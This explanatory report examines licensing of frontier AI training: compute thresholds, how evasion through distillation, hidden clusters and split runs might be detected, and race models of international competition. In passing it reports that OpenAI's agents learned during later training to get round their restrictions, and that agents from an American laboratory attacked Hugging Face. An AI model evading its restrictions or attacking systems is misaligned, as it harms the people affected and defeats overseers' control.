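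Small training runs may benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. In one comparison that Ho cites, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These experiments were tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends.

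If it does extend, a developer that stayed below a threshold would miss much of the progress. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs. A licensing law would give companies a similar incentive.

A single H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If small runs benefited fully from algorithmic progress, one such chip could train the equivalent of the example model after about seven years of progress at the threefold rate, or a little over three years at the tenfold rate. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that controls on compute would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments that want to hold back AI for more than a few months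 will also need to restrict some research, which would be far more intrusive than licensing a few large runs.

Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, this would cut the cost of matching the example model from $34 million to about $2 million in two years.

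### Should the threshold go up or down?

A regulator that wants to prevent a particular ability, such as advanced hacking, has to lower its compute threshold as developers need less compute to produce that ability. A regulator that wants to examine models more capable than any before should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. Such a threshold could rise very quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if current growth continued, the largest runs in 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as those of early 2026.

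Lowering the threshold would cover more startups and academics, and clusters that are harder to find. It may also be unnecessary if society has learned to cope with what older models can do. For example, once companies have fixed the software flaws that a model can exploit, they have less reason to fear a cheap copy of it. But a model that helps people make biological weapons might remain dangerous for much longer.

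Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs to change. The European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold without new legislation. But a developer might spend many months preparing a run, so a licensing law would have to specify whether a new threshold applied to runs already planned or under way.

### Compute that a simple threshold misses

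The formula C = 6ND covers only pretraining. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually used only about 1% as much and developers repeated it many times. That advice is now out of date, because by mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later training took 10% to 20% of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow. A licence that did not cover later training would also leave out the phase in which OpenAI's agents learned to get round their restrictions.

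The EU counts much more computation, including pretraining, generating artificial training data, and fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model), according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. What the law counts can decide whether a rule applies. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 1.8 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning would exceed a threshold of 10^25 only if the law counted both.

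Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a run fails and has to restart from a saved copy, and whether it should count experiments that don't improve the model. If a model keeps learning while people use it, almost all the compute used to run it might count as training. A law could answer each of these questions, but a developer applying for a licence would also have to predict the amounts, and nobody knows in advance how often a run will crash. The regulator could approve a maximum somewhat above the developer's estimate.

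A company might also modify someone else's model. According to Mayer Brown, the EU guidelines generally give that company a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company could add dangerous abilities with far less compute, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues set a separate, much lower limit for further training.

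Training compute does not include the computing a model does when people use it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improves at many tasks when it has more computing time to work on a problem. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047. A year later, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

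Barnett points out that a model that is dangerous only when run with a huge amount of computing may need a large cluster, which officials can monitor. A training licence could include conditions on how the developer runs the model internally, but these would not cover models below the threshold, which need no licence.

### Models trained on other models

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute a developer has to report. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. If the same were possible for the example model, training a copy would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, too little to need a licence under either proposal that would license runs above 10^25 FLOP. Frontier models may not compress as well, since BERT was tiny by comparison.

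A law could count the stronger model's compute as well. This would be fairly simple if one company had trained both models, but another developer wouldn't know how much compute the stronger model took to train. That developer may not even know how much of its own data came from AI, because so much text on the internet is now AI-generated.

Distillation requires somebody to train the stronger model first. Licensing could therefore still delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, even if it didn't stop others from copying it cheaply. Foreign rivals can also use distillation.

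### Alternatives to a compute threshold

The most obvious alternative is to regulate models according to what they can do, but a developer can't reliably predict that before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a rule triggered by dangerous abilities would discourage companies from looking for them. Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute, which adjusts training compute to account for better methods. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but a developer can't measure effective compute until after testing the model.

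A capability trigger could work before training if it applied to the developer's previous model. For instance, a company whose last model could break into well-protected systems might need a licence for its next run of similar size. The trigger would use existing evidence, but it wouldn't cover a company with no previous model.

A licence could also be required for runs above a certain cost, which a developer knows fairly well in advance. Legislators added a test of this kind to SB 1047, so that it would cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train. But as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, companies could train much more capable models without a licence. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, $100 million would buy 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, up from 7 × 10^25 today. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a run of that size would then produce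 a model as capable as one that takes about 10^27 FLOP to train today.

The remaining option, mentioned earlier, is to regulate companies instead. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this to financial regulation, where products change quickly and a safe one can become risky because the firm behind it is badly run. An AI company can likewise lose an important algorithm to a foreign spy, or combine several models that are harmless separately. A rule about individual models could miss both. With company-level rules, regulators would also not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

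A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts already deal with such evasion in banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that small companies could eventually build very dangerous models. Their sample threshold would exempt a startup that spent $34 million on the example run. It might even exempt a company that rented enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4's, at about $700 million, and spent little on anything else. They concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely.

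Their proposal also does not specify what covered companies would have to do. They describe options ranging from publishing safety information to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, but endorse none. A company above the threshold might need a licence for every large run, or might not need one at all.

| Trigger | Can it work before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the design and the planned use of chips | Better methods and distillation reduce the compute needed |
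| Abilities of the new model | Only as a forecast | Forecasts are unreliable, and companies may avoid looking for danger |
| Abilities of the developer's last model | Yes | New companies have no last model |
| Effective compute | Only as a forecast | No agreed way to measure it |
| Cost of the run | Yes | The same money buys a more capable model each year |
| Company's yearly spending | Yes, from accounts and budgets | Small companies are exempt whatever they train |

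A legislature could combine compute and spending thresholds, but the effect would depend heavily on whether a developer had to exceed both or just one. Several American measures require both, which protects startups. If a licence were needed only for runs above 10^25 FLOP by companies that spend over $1 billion a year, a startup could carry out the example run without one. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the startup would need a licence, but so would a large company for even its smallest experiments. A better rule might set a fairly low compute threshold for large companies and a higher one for everyone else. A startup could still train a dangerous model below the higher threshold, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

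## How could unlicensed training be found and stopped?

A government could catch most unlicensed frontier training within its borders using ordinary methods such as reports, audits and informants. Checking another country is much harder, because inspectors need permission to enter and many of the technical tools are unfinished. A hidden cluster of about 10,000 chips might escape notice, and it could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

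### Catching a company at home

If Larkfield started its run on 100,000 rented chips without waiting for its licence, the cloud company that owns the chips would already have much of the evidence. For billing alone, cloud companies record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with how much power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, and finds that cloud companies' ordinary records are among the few that regulators could use immediately.

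Ansari describes one proposal in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total passed some fraction of a compute threshold. They wouldn't need to see the customer's code or data. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, so a warning set at a quarter of that would come after 1.75 million H100-hours. Larkfield's chips would reach that total in less than 18 hours.

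Larkfield could try to avoid this by renting from several companies under different names. The regulator would then have to combine the companies' records, and the companies would have to find out who their customers really are, as banks do. American trade law already requires such checks for a different purpose. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a November rule that requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China more computing power than about 750 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 750 chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so this limit would be low enough for a licensing law too.

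A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it, so the law would have to make data-centre owners report directly. The reporting threshold for large clusters would need to be much lower than the one in President Biden's revoked order, which was 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

Malaysia, a major site for new data centres, shows how little a government may know without such reports. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," its trade minister told parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and any chips covered by US export controls. But some operators only rent out space and power, and an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*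 (2026) warned that they may know little about who ultimately uses the chips.

Electricity records can't replace an on-site count of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its full rating. Ten megawatts could therefore supply about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s at full power, even before allowing for cooling and other equipment.

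Software can help auditors decide where to look. Ansari cites a program that used power, network and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody has systematically tested such programs against customers who try to fool them. Even with honest customers, a program that wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 ordinary jobs would raise 500 false alarms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes another check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

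Employees may be the best source of information about unlicensed training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to use now, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose 100 people know that Larkfield has no licence, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it during the training run. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will report it. With 400 people, the chance is 98%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the chance could be lower than in this invented example if the workforce is loyal or frightened.

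Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.14% of the cost of a run the size of Grok 4's. If a company expected to gain $1 billion from an unlicensed model and thought it had an 80% chance of getting caught, only a fine above $1.25 billion would deter it. If it thought the chance was 20%, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion. A fine also leaves the finished model in existence, so a regulator would want to find the run early and have the power to shut it down. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that stopping companies from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips would be a stronger threat to those that expect to train again.

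IFP, an American think tank, concludes that the threat of legal action alone may make domestic enforcement feasible today.

### Three tasks between rival states

A government that suspects a domestic company of unlicensed training can send officers with a warrant. In other countries, the government must rely on verification, the methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others are keeping it. Each side wants proof that the other isn't training in secret, but neither wants to reveal its models, data or military work.

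Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared proposed agreements, divide the problem into three tasks for governments: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They find that the proposals concentrate on the first task, although the search for hidden chips is likely to fail before the others as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

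The table shows how ready the main methods are, mostly following Ansari's ratings.

| Task | Usable now | Needs more engineering | Still research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | Inspectors in data centres | Software that recognises training even when the operator tries to disguise it | Checks of training records; chips that securely count operations or stop without a licence |
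| Bring new chips under monitoring | Trade records; controls on chipmaking machines | A chip registry; location checks by signal delay | Location checks that resist tampering by a government |
| Find hidden chips | Satellite images and power data for large sites; whistleblowers; intelligence agencies | Telling AI sites from other heavy users of electricity | A reliable way to find small sites |

### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

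Inspection is the simplest method. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification explains that foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, look for signs of tampering and install cameras almost immediately. The United States and Russia let each other inspect their nuclear weapons under the START treaties, so there is a precedent for admitting a rival to very sensitive places.

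*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that relies mainly on inspection. Countries would move their AI chips into monitored data centres, where inspectors would at first have continuous access. Anywhere else, nobody could keep chips together with more than the combined computing capacity of 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many universities and small companies as well as frontier developers.

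An inspector can't tell by looking at busy chips whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers, because the same chips can do both. Inspectors could ask for logs of every job and repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, or they could learn which patterns of power and network use are typical of permitted work. Each method either reveals more about the inspected side's business or relies on technology that isn't ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is fairly optimistic about this trade-off, because governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access.

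If nothing else satisfied the other side, a country could switch its chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they had no power. Barnett regards this as a last resort because the country would also lose the income from running its existing models. IFP expects that a reliable agreement reached today would need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. A treaty meant only to require licences could therefore also stop licensed training.

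### How to check a training record

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to check what chips have done without watching them continuously. It relies on the fact that a model's weights at any moment are the almost unique result of its data, its settings and the training so far. The check has five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model that the chip is holding. It also records a hash, a short code that would not match if anyone later altered the copy.
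2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer matches each hash to a training record. The two sides then repeat parts of the training, on a system that protects the developer's secrets, to test whether that record really produces those weights.
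5. If the record is genuine, it shows how much compute the run used and what data went into it. If the developer refuses to cooperate, inspectors treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors would.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in an illegal run. The number they must examine is roughly:

Chips to inspect = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, P is the chance of success that the inspectors want, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. Shavit imagines a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Completing a run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would take about 1,300 of them. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of those 1,300 will save at least one during the run. So q is about 1 in 8,200, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of success must examine about 19,000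 chips a month.

Inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each can check 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number rises quickly if the threshold falls, and the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors for the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The inspections would also be guaranteed to detect only runs that reach twice the limit, because copies of a model saved before the limit don't show that the run went past it.

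Some of the obstacles are technical. Anyone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its built-in protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage afterwards. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, which the system can't easily distinguish from training, so governments would have to exempt some chips. By 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Ansari still classes this kind of check as research.

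### Hardware that reports or limits use

Inspection could be less intrusive if chips kept trustworthy records themselves. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters to help engineers find faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. A secure counter could report the total compute used in a run. Engineers could also design a chip that needs a regularly renewed digital licence and slows almost to a halt when the licence expires. Under one scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

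Such a chip would make a training licence work almost like a physical key. It would also give whoever issues the digital licences the power to disable another country's computers, which many governments would refuse to accept. Several governments could share that power, so that a large run would start only if they all approved it, but nobody has built a prototype and Ansari calls the idea speculative.

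Another problem is how long secure on-chip controls would take to introduce. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chipmakers began today, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, but older chips would still be around.

Separate devices that work with existing chips might arrive sooner. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Analysts could compare this data with what the operator says it is running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world without requiring either side to trust the other's chips. According to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie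 detector*, researchers have mostly agreed on a first version of a system that combines devices in the data centre with a separate cluster for checking declared work.

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install purpose-built hardware and create a data centre that both sides trust. But by IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. IFP recommends prizes for teams that can cheat on a mock agreement without getting caught, because rivals need a system that works even when someone tries to cheat.

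### Following new chips from the factory

Governments have an advantage with new chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A secret factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to be practical.

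A tracking system would begin at these few factories. Each chip would get a unique number when it was made, and a registry would record every sale, move and repair until the chip was destroyed. Auditors would visit data centres at random and check the chips there against the registry. If a factory refused to take part, the other parties could stop supplying it with machines and materials. In the worst case, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, governments could halt production altogether.

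A chip can also help prove its location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip sends back a coded reply that proves its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

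Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method should work well against smugglers but would be less reliable against a government. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret code and use it to fake the chip's location.

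The United States may soon require something similar. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would introduce location checks for advanced chips and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has yet to pass. The law would help to find chips but not to control how people use them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out requiring a kill switch or a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

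### Finding chips that someone has hidden

If governments could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. That search would be difficult because millions of chips are already spread around the world.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use, but a million chips in one place could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about two weeks.

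A regulator can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI looked only at large, visible sites and identified buildings that house 15% of the chips. Satellites can help find the rest, mainly because large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 such chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 can fit in a shipping container.

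The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size but missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may well do better. The figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

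How long a hidden cluster would need to train a model depends on the size of the cluster and of the training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 a second. They would complete a run of 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Chips in the hidden cluster | 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (about Grok 4) |
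|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 5 months |

A cluster just small enough to avoid satellite detection could therefore exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP within a month, before a whistleblower had much time to come forward. It would need nearly ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and it couldn't realistically match the compute used to train Grok 4. Hidden sites of this size would therefore undermine a low limit much more than a limit near the frontier.

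The gap will grow as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The same 10,000 chips could then train it in 32 days instead of 290.

Even smaller sites could be useful for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a country that develops forbidden methods on a small secret cluster, then uses them for a training run on its large, declared one. Inspectors could catch this by reviewing the methods used in declared runs, but not if the country also did the training in secret.

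Since no single method finds everything, Baker and colleagues would combine technical checks with staff interviews and intelligence gathering. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear material. If governments reached an agreement before the technical tools were ready, they would probably have to rely on intelligence agencies to judge whether the other side was complying.

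### Training spread over several sites

Developers prefer to train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods need much less communication, so a developer could divide a run among sites that would each look too small to matter. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this could already produce models above the thresholds in European and Californian law.

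That conclusion rests on a simulation that goes far beyond any published run. The largest run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. Spreading a run across sites also wastes compute, and the waste tends to increase with the number of sites. Companies now have little reason to accept that waste, but a strict licensing law might give them one.

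Governments can respond without finding every site. Dividing a run among sites makes it less efficient, so it needs more chips, and a registry that covers most of the world's supply makes it harder to assemble enough of them. More sites also mean more staff, landlords and suppliers who might talk, and a longer run gives them more time to talk. Rahman recommends combining chip registries with rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. A law could also count all the compute used to train one model, wherever the training took place, so that dividing a run would not make it legal.

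### When a state won't admit inspectors

Finding unlicensed training depends largely on consent. A country that has not joined the agreement need not admit inspectors, install sensors, hand over electricity records or let anyone examine its chips. Other countries could still use satellites, trade records and spies. These might reveal a data centre with 100,000 chips, but they would seldom show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Even a country that joined might allow too little access. Koopmanschap and Barten don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

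A government that finds an unlicensed training run still has to stop it. At home, a regulator can get a court order and have the power cut off. Against another country, the government has only the usual tools of foreign policy, from protest and sanctions to force, and it may have less than a month to use them before the model is finished.

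## Does licensing at home help if a rival country keeps training?

Licensing at home can still lower the risk of a catastrophe if it makes domestic training much safer without greatly shortening the country's lead (how many months its most advanced developers are ahead of those elsewhere). If licensing lets foreign developers who are more reckless get ahead, it can raise the risk instead. Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at four to nine months, so a licensing system would have room for some caution but not for repeated long delays.

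An outside state is a country that could host frontier training but hasn't joined the licensing regime. Its developers might overtake developers waiting for permission in the licensing country. The outside state might also attract companies, staff or training runs from the licensing country, a problem called leakage. Its developers might also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People in the licensing country could then get an ability that the regulator had kept out of domestic models.

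Supporters of licensing reply that training advanced AI at home is dangerous whether or not other countries do it too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American laboratory, and no rule in China would have stopped them. Supporters also argue that foreign developers learn from the leader, so slowing the leader slows them too. They add that a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety.

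### When does a licence lower total risk?

A small model helps to weigh these arguments. Let q be the chance that the licensing country's developers reach some dangerous capability first, r the chance that they then cause a catastrophe, and u the chance that the outside state's developers cause one if they arrive first. If only the first arrival matters:

Total risk = qr + (1 − q)u

Licensing changes q from q0 to q1, and r from r0 to r1. It lowers total risk only if:

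q1(u − r1) > q0(u − r0)

Each side of this inequality multiplies the domestic developers' chance of arriving first by how much safer they are than the outsider. Suppose licensing cuts their chance of arriving first from 90% to 60%, and their risk of catastrophe from 15% to 8%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them.

| Outsider's risk (u) | First arrival only, no licence | First arrival only, licence | Both arrive, no licence | Both arrive, licence |
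|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 8.8% | 23.5% | 17.2% |
| 15% | 15.0% | 10.8% | 27.8% | 21.8% |
| 20% | 15.5% | 12.8% | 32.0% | 26.4% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 16.8% | 40.5% | 35.6% |
| 40% | 17.5% | 20.8% | 49.0% | 44.8% |

If only the first arrival matters, licensing helps when the outsider's risk is 20% but does slight harm when it is 30%, with the break-even point at 29%. If the outsider is no more dangerous than domestic developers would be without a licence, licensing lowers total risk however much it shortens the lead. So to show that licensing at home would make a catastrophe more likely, a critic has to argue that the rival is both close behind and considerably more reckless than the country's own companies.

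The calculation assumes that the first country to build the dangerous capability ends the danger from everyone else, perhaps by using its AI to build strong defences. The last two columns instead assume that both countries eventually build it and that their risks are independent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − u). Licensing then lowers the total risk in every row, but the total stays high because the outsider's risk hasn't changed.

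Licensing could also change u, the outsider's risk. If licensed developers published safety research that cut u from 30% to 25%, total risk in the first-arrival case would be 14.8%, compared with 16.5% without a licence. But a rival that suddenly saw a chance to win might take less care, which would raise u.

Amodei and others also fear an authoritarian state with powerful AI, even if the AI works exactly as intended. They would count a fall in q from 90% to 60% as a serious loss, whatever its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

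### Why racing developers take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of why competitors cut corners on safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

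If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

In the model, e is the enmity between teams and μ is how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. When both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk, and raising μ also makes the race safer.

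If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to lower its own safety level and overtake. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. This is a problem for licensing because reports and inspections could show rivals how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

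In this version, a licence can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the lead. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. Without a licensing law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If a law made it choose 0.9, the second team could win with a safety level just below 0.3, and the risk would rise to about 70%. With a lead of only 0.2, the same law would cut the risk from 80% to about 30%, because the second team could win while being far more careful than the leader would have been without the law. These figures assume that the second team takes no more risk than it needs to win, which real developers could hardly judge so precisely.

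*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which is completely safe. If a government thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough, pausing can be in its own interest even while its rival races. In one region of the model, called "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. This region most closely matches the case where one country licenses AI at home and its rival stays outside the scheme. When the two countries are nearly level, both usually race in the model.

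In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

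The researchers found no significant difference between the versions with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, though they had expected the higher risk to make people more careful. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. This supports the worry that a licence could make domestic developers reckless if they felt they were losing. But the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both sides, and governments may behave differently from people playing for small stakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

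### Can a country spend its lead on safety?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader that slows down while a follower keeps racing. The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn, so it takes longer to catch a leader that has stopped than the size of the lead suggests. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed:

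Catch-up time = ln(1 + k) ÷ d

Here d is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and k is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If d is 13.2% and k is 3.9, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up.

Gan then calculates the risk of catastrophe between the arrival of AI that automates machine learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One starting assumption, from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is that development at full speed carries a 75% risk even without a foreign rival. The results are therefore useful mainly for comparing policies.

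| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses all its compute to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps capability research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% | 41% | 86% |
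| Uses only older models in its research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

A 12-month pause does far more good if the leader uses it for safety research. Most of that benefit would be lost if a licensing law only left chips idle or freed them to serve customers.

The last two policies make the leader safer but raise global risk when the first arrival ends the danger. They slow the leader late, when models are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up then. This is a problem for licensing, because a regulator would naturally become stricter as models became more dangerous. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build its successors resembles the rule about older models. To avoid this effect, a regulator could ask for more safety work early, while models were weaker, instead of saving its toughest demands for the end.

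Sharing safety research also lowers the risk. If both countries finish, the risk is 94% with a 12-month pause, but it falls to 47% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

A domestic licence would also restrain the race between American laboratories, which has nothing to do with China. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three competing laboratories would get through the same period in 18 months, while a common rule limiting their research compute would stretch it to 69 months. If only one laboratory held back, the others would slow down only partly. A licence that applied to every American developer would work as a common rule. But if the laboratories moved at the pace that would suit them without foreign competition, a foreign rival would overtake them after about 14 months.

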